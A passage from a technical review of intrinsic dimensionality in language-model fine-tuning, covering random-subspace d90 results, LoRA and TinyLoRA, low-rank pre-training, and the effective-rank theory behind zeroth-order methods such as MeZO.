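| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The well-known figure of 200 parameters is rounded from the 207 in the bottom row, which is the lowest of 16 measurements and comes from the smaller of the two tasks. The other 15 range from 322 to 9,295, so "a few hundred to a few thousand" would be a fairer summary. Even 9,295 is a tiny fraction of a model's parameters, so the basic finding does not depend on the lowest measurement.

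### How demanding the 90% threshold is

Reaching 90% of the full score is much less demanding on MRPC than on a ten-class task such as MNIST. Guessing on MNIST gives 10%, so a network that reaches 90% of the full score has learned most of what there is to learn. On MRPC, about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning gives 90% accuracy, the threshold for d90 is 81%. Full fine-tuning then adds 23 points to the score from always answering "yes", and the restricted model has to add only 14 of them, or about 60%. Tuning 207 parameters therefore gives a substantial improvement, but "90% of full performance" overstates it. Measuring the share of the improvement recovered would be a stricter test for any task on which a trivial answer already scores well.

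The threshold is easy to meet, which lowers the estimates, but choosing the subspace at random raises them. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimates crude upper bounds and expect the true numbers to be much lower. A single well-chosen dimension is always enough in principle, because the straight line from the pretrained parameters to the fine-tuned ones contains a solution. But finding that line requires fine-tuning the model first. The result is interesting because directions chosen without any knowledge of the task work at all.

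Fine-tuning in a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions works only because good solutions are abundant near the pretrained model. With the plain method, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 dimensions for MRPC. For any particular target in the full space, the nearest point in a random 322-dimensional subspace is closer than the starting point by only about one part in two million. So the restricted model cannot be approaching the solution that ordinary fine-tuning would find. It must find a different one, which is possible only if solutions are so plentiful that a random subspace is likely to contain one.

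So the experiment shows only that fine-tuning can succeed in a few hundred dimensions, not that ordinary fine-tuning moves in so few. Aghajanyan and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse a fine-tuned model does on new examples than on its training data. Apart from constants, the bound is √(d/m), where m is now the number of training examples, and the total number of parameters doesn't appear in it. But the bound covers only models trained inside the subspace, and they acknowledged that research had yet to show that standard SGD stays in one.

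### Pre-training and model size

If solutions are abundant near a pretrained model, pre-training presumably moved the model to that region. To check, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six language tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily, although pre-training never used data from those tasks. Harder tasks needed more dimensions at every stage. For example, ANLI, which consists of logical inference questions written to fool language models, needed more than Yelp Polarity, which asks whether a review is positive.

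This is stronger evidence than the headline number, because the architecture stayed the same and only the amount of pre-training changed. Later checkpoints also scored higher after full fine-tuning, so the restricted versions had to reach a higher threshold, and they did so with fewer dimensions.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Across publicly available models, including BERT, RoBERTa, BART, T5 and XLNet, those with more parameters tended to have a lower d90 on MRPC and on other tasks. But these models also differed in their training data and methods. Aghajanyan and colleagues said that the right experiment would be to train one kind of model at many sizes, but that they lacked the resources to do it. Their table also shows an exception within the BERT family, where BERT-Large needed more dimensions for MRPC than BERT-Base did with the plain method.

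### From random subspaces to LoRA

The practical descendant of this work is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which has become a standard way to fine-tune language models. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, note that the intrinsic dimension results motivated it. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W of the model fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

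W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With rank r = 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so together they contain 8,192 numbers. "Rank" here means the rank of the change to a weight matrix, not the rank of the Hessian.

Unlike the random subspace method, LoRA learns the directions in which each matrix changes, because training chooses both A and B. It is also far less restrictive. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that even at rank 1, LoRA has about 3 million trainable parameters when applied to Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. This is roughly 15,000 times the 207 in the RoBERTa result, so LoRA's success shows that fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of a model's parameters, but not that a few hundred are enough.

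Prasad and colleagues used LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, and looked for the smallest LoRA that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. The problems and the model stayed the same, and only the form of the solutions varied:

| Solutions in the training data | Trainable parameters needed |
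|---|---|
| Python programs, which a computer then runs | 1.5 million |
| Explanations by a larger model | 2.1 million |
| Explanations by a larger model, half of them wrong | 257 million |
| Bare equations | 533 million |
| Answers only | 5.2 billion |

The last figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank LoRA has more parameters than the matrices it modifies. The smallest and largest values differ by a factor of about 3,500, so these maths problems have no single intrinsic dimension. That dimension depends on how well the training data connects the questions to the answers. Across 14 ways of writing the solutions, those that needed fewer parameters also tended to give better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

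These experiments only partly support the idea that larger models need fewer parameters. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 needed fewer than the 1-billion-parameter version when fine-tuned on explanations written by a larger model (2.1 million against 7.3 million), but many more when fine-tuned on answers only (5.2 billion against 119 million). The smaller model had to reach only 24% accuracy, so neither comparison isolates the effect of model size.

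### Reasoning with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues wanted adapters smaller than LoRA allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from a decomposition of each weight matrix, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, which picks out the few input and output directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. They keep the top two and change the matrix only within them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed, random 2×2 matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share, so in the extreme case it adjusts a single number for the whole model.

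TinyLoRA searches a random subspace of a space determined by the pretrained weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 196 weight matrices, that space has 784 dimensions, because each matrix can receive any two-by-two change. TinyLoRA's parameter counts are therefore not directly comparable with d90, which is measured using random subspaces of the full parameter space.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on GSM8K. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is correct. In supervised training, it learns to imitate written solutions. Before this training, the model scored 76%.

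| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

They explain the difference by how much information the model has to learn under each method. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. A written solution contains hundreds of words, most of them incidental, and supervised training makes the model reproduce them all. This would also explain why MRPC needs so few parameters even though its training is supervised, since each label is a single yes or no. It may partly explain why Prasad and colleagues needed at least 1.5 million parameters for supervised training on GSM8K, over 100,000 times as many, though they also used a different model and a different kind of adapter.

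Reinforcement learning in general seems to need little capacity. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a report that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal rank. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive performance guarantees on new problems, by the same reasoning as the √(d/m) bound.

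On six maths benchmarks, most of them much harder than GSM8K, the same model averaged 40.3% untrained and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. With 13 trained parameters it averaged 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement, and with 196 it recovered 87% of the improvement. The 90% rule can be badly misleading here, because 50.1% is more than 90% of 55.2%, so by that rule 13 parameters are enough. On GSM8K alone, the untrained model scored 88.2% in this set of experiments and the fully fine-tuned one 91.7%, so the untrained model already passes and its d90 is zero.

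The headline gain from 13 parameters depends on which of two baselines is used for the same model on the same benchmark. The gain is 15 points over the 76% baseline but fewer than four over the 88.2% baseline.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They add that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned score. This supports the earlier trend with model size without mixing unrelated models.

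### Testing very small updates on other models

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained ten models with a simplified TinyLoRA in which all the weight matrices share the same coefficients. With up to four parameters, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B changed by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Llama and Mistral had plenty of room to improve, since a LoRA of rank 32 raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points.

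Qwen2.5-7B did improve, but the size of the gain depends on how the model produces its answers. A language model can either pick the most probable token at every step, known as greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues measured both. The first row below gives the untrained model's score and the others give the change after reinforcement learning on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes:

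| Trained parameters | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 1 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | +8.4 | −1.1 | +7.5 | −0.1 |
| 16 | +14.8 | +0.7 | +14.8 | +4.6 |

Training 16 parameters raises GSM8K accuracy to 79.7% when answers are sampled randomly, still below the 88.0% that the untrained model achieves with greedy decoding. On MATH-500, the corresponding figures are 58.3% and 64.0%. Most of the benefit could therefore come from making the model's random answers more like its most probable ones, rather than from enabling it to solve many new problems. A LoRA with 81 million parameters, trained on the harder MATH problems, reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with random sampling, above the untrained model's greedy score. A difference in decoding might also explain why the 13-parameter paper has two different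 GSM8K baselines.

Kulkarni and colleagues then replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which uses no gradients. It tries a setting of the coefficients, scores the resulting model on 256 problems, and chooses the next setting from all the scores so far. With up to four parameters, it did at least as well as the gradient-based method overall. With 256, it scored about five points lower on MATH-500 for the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. So training without backpropagation is easy when someone has already reduced the problem to four dimensions. The evolution strategies of Qiu and colleagues perturb all of a model's billions of parameters, without any such reduction.

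### Low-rank pre-training

If so few dimensions are enough for fine-tuning, a similar restriction might let pre-training use fewer resources. Researchers have tried several less extreme versions. GaLore keeps the full weight matrices but confines each update to a low-rank subspace. CoLA builds the model out of thin matrices from the start. ReLoRA repeatedly trains a LoRA, adds it to the weights and starts a new one, so the total change can have a much higher rank than any single LoRA.

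*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared these three methods and two others with ordinary pre-training, for models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. It used ranks of 128 and 256, which leave millions of trainable parameters, but the low-rank methods did not produce equivalent models, even when they predicted text almost equally well. The loss rose and then fell along a straight line from one method's parameters to another's, and this barrier grew as training went on. The internal signals of the low-rank models also drifted from those of the ordinary model, especially in the later layers. A model's success at predicting text did not reliably indicate its ranking on 11 other language tasks.

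A different solution isn't necessarily worse, and 350 million parameters is small by current standards. But no experiment in this comparison came close to pre-training a model with only a few hundred free parameters, and the ImageNet result suggests that none could. Fine-tuning needs so few because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pre-training, which adjusts every parameter over a vast amount of text.

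## The view that low effective rank makes convergence independent of parameter count

Fine-tuning can succeed in a few hundred dimensions, but Malladi and colleagues tuned all the parameters of large language models with a zeroth-order method, which uses only loss values. They argued that the flatness of the loss makes this possible. A random error in the parameters does harm only in directions where the loss curves. If there are few such directions, most of the error in a zeroth-order step does almost no harm, and the bound on how much slower the method is than SGD doesn't depend on the number of parameters. This was still the usual explanation in November 2026. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, give it as the reason zeroth-order methods work on language models.

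### Estimating a gradient from two loss values

Malladi and colleagues call their method MeZO, for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. The random vector z has one entry per parameter, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. From the losses L₊ and L₋ on a batch of examples, with the parameters at θ + εz and θ − εz, MeZO computes

ĝ = ((L₊ − L₋) / 2ε) z

and replaces θ with θ − ηĝ. Here ε is a small number such as 0.001. The fraction, which is the slope along z, is then close to z·g, where g is the gradient on that batch, so ĝ is approximately (z·g)z.

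Storing z would double the memory needed, because z is as long as the list of parameters. MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates z for each of the two shifts, the return to θ and the update. Anyone who has the original model can also rebuild the tuned one from the seed and the 20,000 measured slopes, which take up less than 0.1 megabytes even for a model with 66 billion parameters.

Although ĝ equals g on average, a single estimate is almost perpendicular to g in a large model. With 13 billion parameters, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/114,000, which is one divided by the square root of the parameter count.

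### Why the worst case is d times slower

The calculation is simplest if z always has length √d, where d is the number of parameters. The squared length of ĝ is then d(z·g)². The average of (z·g)² is ‖g‖², so a single estimate has an average squared length of d‖g‖².

MeZO can also average n estimates from n independent draws. The squared length of their sum contains n² products. Of these, n multiply an estimate by itself and average d‖g‖² each, while the other n(n − 1) multiply two independent estimates and average only ‖g‖² each. Dividing the total by n² gives

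average of ‖ĝ‖² = ((d + n − 1) / n) ‖g‖²

The descent lemma turns this length into a speed. If no direction has a curvature above ℓ, then for any estimate ĝ that is right on average,

average change in loss ≤ −η‖∇L‖² + ½η²ℓ × average of ‖ĝ‖²

where ∇L is the gradient on the whole training set. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. It is the same for MeZO and SGD, because both estimates are right on average. The second is a penalty for overshooting, and it is (d + n − 1)/n times larger for MeZO. The bound guarantees a decrease only while the gain exceeds the penalty, so with n = 1 the largest safe learning rate is d times smaller than SGD's. The guaranteed decrease per step is also d times smaller. At that rate, 625 steps of SGD on a 13-billion-parameter model would correspond to about 8 trillion steps of MeZO.

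### Counting curvature instead of length

The penalty ½η²ℓ‖ĝ‖² treats every direction as if it were as sharp as the sharpest. Malladi and colleagues replace ℓ with a matrix H that bounds the Hessian, so that the loss curves upwards in each direction no more than H allows. The penalty becomes ½η²ĝᵀHĝ, and its average depends on the average of ĝĝᵀ. For normally distributed z and n = 1, this is

average of ĝĝᵀ = ‖g‖²I + 2ggᵀ

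where I is the identity matrix. The term ‖g‖²I is noise, spread evenly over all d directions, and the other term lies along the gradient. The average penalty is therefore

½η² (‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg)

where tr(H) is the trace. The noise is as long as before, with a squared length of d‖g‖², but each part of it now costs only as much as the curvature in its own direction. The noise in all d directions together costs tr(H), where the old bound charged dℓ.

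If H has effective rank at most r and no eigenvalue above ℓ, then tr(H) is at most rℓ and gᵀHg is at most ℓ‖g‖². The whole penalty is then at most ½η²ℓ(r + 2)‖g‖², compared with ½η²ℓ‖g‖² for SGD. For n estimates, the same calculation gives a penalty γ times SGD's, with

γ = (r + n + 1) / n

With a learning rate smaller than SGD's by the slowdown factor γ, MeZO's guaranteed decrease per step is also smaller by exactly γ, and d no longer appears. If the loss curves equally in every direction, r equals d and the worst-case dependence on d returns.

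For example, the earlier billion-parameter model has ten Hessian eigenvalues of 1. If the rest are exactly zero, the noise in ĝ has a squared length a billion times that of the gradient, but only ten parts in a billion of it fall in directions where the loss curves, so γ is 12. If the rest are each one millionth, the effective rank is 1,010 and γ is 1,012.

For a 13-billion-parameter model with n = 1 and an illustrative r of 200, γ is about 202 instead of 13 billion, so 625 steps of SGD correspond to about 126,000 steps of MeZO.

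Increasing n reduces γ but requires more runs of the model per step. With r = 200, averaging ten estimates instead of one lowers γ from 202 to 21 but raises the number of runs per step from two to 20. The total number of runs is proportional to r + n + 1, which is lowest at n = 1. Malladi and colleagues compared n = 1, 4 and 16, using 10,000 runs in each case, and found that larger n gave marginal gains at best. This result is consistent with both the bound and the worst-case bound, which has d in place of r.

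### How tight the bound is

The slowdown factor γ compares the guaranteed speeds of MeZO and SGD, which can differ from their actual speeds. SGD's guarantee covers the worst case, in which the gradient points along the sharpest direction. If the curvature along the gradient is only a tenth of the maximum, SGD's penalty is a tenth of its worst-case value, while MeZO's hardly changes because it comes mostly from noise. MeZO's penalty is then about 10r times SGD's, so over a single step MeZO can be further behind SGD than γ suggests.

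Over many steps SGD can't fully exploit this advantage, because too high a learning rate makes the parameters diverge along the sharpest direction, as in the two-parameter valley. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, worked out the corresponding limit for zeroth-order descent on a quadratic loss. With eigenvalues λᵢ, the average squared distance from the minimum stays bounded up to the learning rate η that solves

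Σ ηλᵢ / (2(1 − ηλᵢ)) = 1

This critical rate lies between 2/(tr(H) + 2λ) and 2/tr(H), where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The lower end equals MeZO's bound for n = 1 without batch noise. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 2/λ, which is between r and r + 2 times the critical rate, where r is the effective rank. In the valley with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, the effective rank is 1.001 and the critical rate is about 0.00067, a third of gradient descent's limit of 0.002.

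Song, Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks, computing each loss on the whole training set. Under ordinary gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. Under zeroth-order descent, the trace of the Hessian settled just below 2/η. The learning rate therefore influences the trace, which is not fixed by the task alone. A Hessian measured after training with backpropagation may give the wrong γ for a zeroth-order run, because the two methods lead to regions with different curvature.

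### From one step to convergence

A guaranteed decrease at each step doesn't show that training reaches a low loss, because the gradient could shrink to nothing on the way. Malladi and colleagues rule this out with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality:

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. On a plateau or in a poor local minimum, the gradient is zero but the loss is above L*, so the inequality excludes both. It still allows many equally good solutions and a loss that isn't convex.

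They also assume that the variance of the single-example gradients is at most α(L − L*) for some constant α, so that batch noise fades as the loss approaches its minimum. If, in addition, the effective rank stays at or below r at every step, then the number of steps needed to come within δ of L* is at most proportional to

(r/n + 1) × (ℓ/μ + ℓα/(μ²B)) × log((L₀ − L*)/δ)

where L₀ is the starting loss and B is the batch size. The second and third factors are the bound for SGD, and the first is the slowdown. Malladi and colleagues check the noise condition only in simple cases, such as squared error on a model that is linear in its parameters and can fit every example. There α equals Nℓr, where N is the number of training examples, so the effective rank also enters the bound for SGD.

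*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar result for quadratic losses. If the Hessian A has smallest eigenvalue μ and largest eigenvalue ℓ, the paper's bound on the number of steps is proportional to tr(A)/μ, whereas earlier analyses gave dℓ/μ. Since tr(A) equals rℓ, this is the same improvement from d to r.

Neither result makes the total number of steps independent of d on such a loss. Each of the d eigenvalues is at least μ, so tr(A) is at least dμ and tr(A)/μ is at least d. With ten eigenvalues of 1 and a billion of one millionth, tr(A)/μ is about 1.01 billion. Zeroth-order descent is only about a thousand times slower than gradient descent here because the effective rank is low, but the flat directions that keep the rank low also make gradient descent take about a million steps.

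In practice, training doesn't have to reach the bottom of every flat direction. Yue and colleagues have a second bound that doesn't involve μ and is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to tr(A)/δ times the squared distance to a solution. The number of steps could be far smaller under this bound when the target is modest and a good solution is close, as seems to be the case after pre-training.

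A small trace lets zeroth-order descent take large steps, while a small effective rank means only that it isn't much slower than gradient descent. In linear regression with d parameters and inputs of length 1, for example, the trace is 1 for any d. If the inputs point equally in all directions, every eigenvalue is 1/d and the effective rank is d. Zeroth-order descent is then d times slower than gradient descent, but only because gradient descent can take steps d times larger.

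### The fine-tuning experiments

Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO mainly on OPT, a family of language models from Meta, with 1,000 training examples per task. They tuned either all the parameters, a LoRA, or a prefix, which is a short set of trainable internal signals inserted at each layer of a frozen model. The table gives scores for seven of the 11 tasks with the 13-billion-parameter model:

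| Task | Untrained | MeZO, all parameters | MeZO, best variant | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a review positive? | 58.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| SQuAD: answer questions about a passage | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 80.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD: fill in a missing name | 81.2 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| BoolQ: answer yes or no about a passage | 59.0 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
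| WIC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 55.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| CB: does a text imply a statement? | 46.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

The earlier count of seven successes in 11 tasks uses the best variant for each task. With all parameters tuned, the case that matters most for the theory, MeZO came within one point of backpropagation or beat it on six tasks. Two of those six, COPA and ReCoRD, are weak evidence about speed because backpropagation left the model worse than it started. On ReCoRD, MeZO gained only half a point. The results on SST-2 and SQuAD are more impressive, since MeZO gained over 30 points on each and nearly matched backpropagation. On CB, it fell 14 points short of backpropagation.

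MeZO worked only when the training examples included a prompt, such as "It was" after a film review, which the model completes with "great" or "terrible". The researchers compared training with and without prompts on RoBERTa-large, using 16 examples per class:

| Task | With prompt | Without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two classes) | 89.6% | 51.9% |
| SNLI (three classes) | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| TREC (six classes) | 66.7% | 19.5% |

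Without a prompt, the model did little better than guessing. Malladi and colleagues argue that a prompt makes the new task resemble pre-training, so that the model has in effect already trained on it and the loss around the model's starting point has a low effective rank. But a prompt also gives the model a better starting point, and RoBERTa-large with a prompt scores 79% on SST-2 before any tuning. The researchers didn't measure the Hessian with or without the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better starting point from that of a flatter loss.

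The MeZO paper's evidence against the worst-case bound is better. If the number of steps were proportional to the number of parameters, tuning a small LoRA or a prefix should be hundreds of times faster than tuning the whole model. On SST-2 and SNLI, all three variants improved at about the same speed over the first 5,000 steps. This fits the view that the parameter count hardly matters, but it doesn't show that effective rank is the reason. A LoRA has its own Hessian, and the bound relates MeZO's speed only to that of SGD on the same parameters. The speeds would match only if the effective rank and the speed of SGD were both similar for the LoRA and the full model, or if differences in the two cancelled.

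Attempts to reduce the noise in the estimates didn't help either. Malladi and colleagues rescaled the noise in each layer by the size of that layer's gradient. When they estimated those sizes without backpropagation, accuracy on TREC fell from 66.7% to below 40%. When they used backpropagation only to compute the sizes, accuracy was about the same as without rescaling. They take this as a sign that the total variance of the estimate is the wrong quantity to study. That is consistent with their theory, which implies that noise in flat directions should not harm optimisation.

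MeZO can also train directly on accuracy, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Accuracy jumps when an answer switches between right and wrong, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Yet training on accuracy with 512 examples per class raised RoBERTa-large from 79.0% to 92.7% on SST-2 and from 32.0% to 68.6% on TREC. Averaging over random perturbations smooths out the jumps, and the smoothed objective might have a low effective rank, but observing these gains doesn't require assuming that it does.

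### Why the ratio of 32 does not measure the effective rank

On OPT, MeZO took 32 times as many steps as backpropagation, but the researchers fixed both budgets in advance, so this ratio does not measure γ. If it did, the effective rank would be 30. Backpropagation's 625 steps were five passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 8. MeZO used batches of 16, so it processed 64 times as many examples, each of them twice. For RoBERTa-large, the budgets were 100,000 steps for MeZO and 1,000 for backpropagation, a ratio of 100.

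The bound compares MeZO with SGD, but the backpropagation runs used Adam, which often needs far fewer steps than SGD on language models. The ratio could therefore be larger than γ. It could also be smaller, because the two methods didn't reach the same loss. Backpropagation had mostly converged after its five passes, while MeZO could still improve after 20,000 steps and was well behind on several tasks.

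Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar loss. Gollapudi and colleagues studied a version of MeZO that limits how much any one training example can influence a step. On SNLI it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 80.9% to about 83% but ended with a higher training loss than MeZO without the limit. The bound applies to the loss, so counting the steps needed to reach a given accuracy wouldn't test it. Estimating γ properly would require running SGD and MeZO with the same batch size and a well-tuned learning rate for each, then counting the steps each takes to reach the same loss.

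Training can also take more steps but use less compute. On the 30-billion-parameter model, backpropagation needed eight times as many GPUs as MeZO and took 7.7 times as long per step. MeZO therefore used about half as many GPU-hours, despite taking 32 times as many steps.

### How much the assumption demands

The theorem requires a single matrix H, with low effective rank, that bounds the Hessian at every point within a distance ηdG of the current parameters, not just at the current parameters themselves. Here G is the length of the largest single-example gradient. The distance ηdG is the longest step MeZO could take. If z has length √d and points exactly along the gradient, z·g can be as large as √d × G, and the step then has length η × √d × √d × G.

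With 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, one of the values used for OPT, the radius is 1,300G. The experiments used normally distributed z, and the version of the theorem for that case doubles the radius to 2,600G. If a typical parameter has a size of 0.02, the parameter vector has a norm of about 2,300. If G is around 1, the larger region therefore includes the model with every parameter set to zero, along with many other broken models. It is hard to see why the loss should have a low effective rank over such a region.

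In the theory, a smaller effective rank gives a greater speed-up but also enlarges the region over which the assumption has to hold. The recommended learning rate of about 1/(rℓ) gives this region a radius of dG/(rℓ). With 13 billion parameters and r = 200, the radius is 65 million times larger than it would be with r = d.

This part of the problem is mostly an artefact of the proof. A random z almost never points along the gradient, and a typical step is only about η√d‖g‖ long, or 0.011‖g‖. The slope z·g follows a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖g‖, so it exceeds 10‖g‖ less than once in 10²² draws. Even if the bound assumes the maximum curvature ℓ for those rare steps, they add a negligible amount to the average penalty. A radius of about 0.11G would therefore be enough, which is a far more plausible requirement.

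Even in a smaller region, one matrix H still has to cover every Hessian. Suppose ℓ is 1 and the Hessian at each point has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1, but the direction of its eigenvector varies across the region and includes 1,000 perpendicular directions. Each Hessian has an effective rank of 1, but H needs a curvature of at least 1 in all 1,000 directions, so its trace is at least 1,000. Since ℓ is 1, none of H's eigenvalues can exceed 1, so its effective rank is also at least 1,000.

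Whether this happens in real networks is unclear. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the dominant subspace changes slowly in small classifiers, but they measured it along the training path, and the assumption covers every direction away from that path. A low effective rank at one point therefore does not establish the assumption. The trace of the Hessian at that point also does not give the trace of H, because negative eigenvalues reduce the Hessian's trace but not the trace of H.

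MeZO could still be fast even if the assumption failed, because the penalty depends on the average curvature along its random steps, not on the worst curvature nearby. In the example with 1,000 directions, if the sharp direction at each point is unrelated to the direction of the step, the average penalty is about the same as for a single Hessian of effective rank 1. A proof based on this average would need a weaker assumption and would be closer to what happens in training.

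### Later versions of the bound

The 2023 paper by Yue and colleagues goes beyond quadratic losses, but its measure of dimension is even more demanding than a bound over a ball. It is a sum over the Hessian's eigenvalues, each taken without its sign and raised to some power, at whichever point in the whole parameter space makes that sum largest. They also assume that the Hessian changes smoothly. For convex losses, their faster algorithm needs a number of loss evaluations proportional to

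S/δ^(1/2) + d/δ^(2/7)

where S is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, δ is the target error, and logarithms and other constants are left out. The term with S dominates as δ approaches zero, so they describe the dominant term as independent of dimension. But if d is a million times S, this happens only when δ is below about 10⁻²⁸. At any realistic accuracy, the term with d is larger.

*Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that perturb only a small part of the parameter space at each step. If that part has s dimensions, the radius in the assumption is proportional to s instead of d. Perturbing 1% of a 13-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ would reduce the radius from 2,600G to about 26G. The paper's theorem also allows a perturbation of finite size, whereas Malladi and colleagues let the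 perturbation size ε shrink to zero.

The price is that a small subspace may miss the directions that matter. Park and colleagues measure this with an alignment ρ, which is the trace of H within the subspace divided by the largest eigenvalue of H. Apart from constants, their bound after T steps contains

(r²/ρ + s²/d) / T

They call this rate dimension-free, and it is about r/T in the ideal case where ρ is close to r and s is small enough. But they show that for a random subspace, ρ averages s/d times the effective rank. Substituting this gives rd/s + s²/d, which grows with the cube root of d even when s is chosen to minimise it. With r = 200 and 13 billion parameters, this minimum is about 150,000. The bound is therefore independent of d only if the perturbations are biased towards the curved directions.

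The average alignment is the same for random low-dimensional projections, random sets of single parameters and random blocks. Park and colleagues therefore chose the quickest to run, which perturbs one block of the model at a time. On the 13-billion-parameter OPT, it was up to 2.77 times as fast as MeZO. It was faster because it moved less data through memory, while the number of steps stayed about the same. This agrees with the earlier finding that tuning fewer parameters doesn't greatly reduce the number of steps.

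*Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Kairun Zhang, Haoyu Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each block of parameters its own noise scale. It assumes that the Hessian has no curvature linking parameters in different blocks. A block with a large trace and a small gradient adds a lot to the penalty and little to the gain, so it should receive smaller perturbations. The paper proves that adjusting the noise in this way can give a tighter bound than MeZO's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 291 such blocks, so there are few scales to set, and small auxiliary networks learn them. The method reached a lower training loss than the best competing zeroth-order method on 23 of 28 combinations of model and task. This suggests that differences in curvature between blocks are useful in practice, although it doesn't show how large the effective rank is.

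Zhe Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, explain the weak effect of d without using effective rank. They ask how a step on one example changes the model's outputs on another. For ordinary SGD, this depends on inner products between the gradients of the outputs on the two examples. A zeroth-order step replaces each gradient with its projections onto the random perturbations. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve inner products, with an error that depends on the number of perturbations and not on d. In their account, the error also depends on the number of possible outputs, which for a language model is its vocabulary size.

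They tested this on a network with 29,624 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. With 125 perturbations per step, the inner products between a 4 and a 9 were close to their true values, while those between a 0 and a 1 were still far off. MeZO uses only one perturbation per step, so its individual steps are much noisier and it must average over many of them. The analysis also assumes a learning rate small enough for curvature to be negligible. It can explain why the effect of a small step on the outputs doesn't become noisier as models grow, but not how large a step can be, which the trace of the Hessian limits.

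## The view that learning happens in the low-curvature directions

In the bound for MeZO, flat directions matter because noise along them does no harm. Song and colleagues go further and argue that learning happens in these directions. They tested this by training networks with only the dominant component of each update, and then with only the bulk component, an experiment that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left to others.

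### Training with one subspace removed

Song and colleagues trained three small classifiers: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They used SGD with a batch size of 50, a constant learning rate and squared-error loss. In all three, the top k Hessian eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes, were far larger than the next k, and the gradient soon moved into the dominant subspace, which is spanned by the top k eigenvectors.

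They measured alignment as the length of the gradient's dominant component divided by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio is the square root of f_top. When its running average passed 0.95 (an f_top of about 0.90), they switched from SGD to either Dom-SGD, which projects each update onto the dominant subspace, or Bulk-SGD, which projects it onto the bulk subspace. They recomputed the subspaces at every step, so a drifting subspace can't explain the results.

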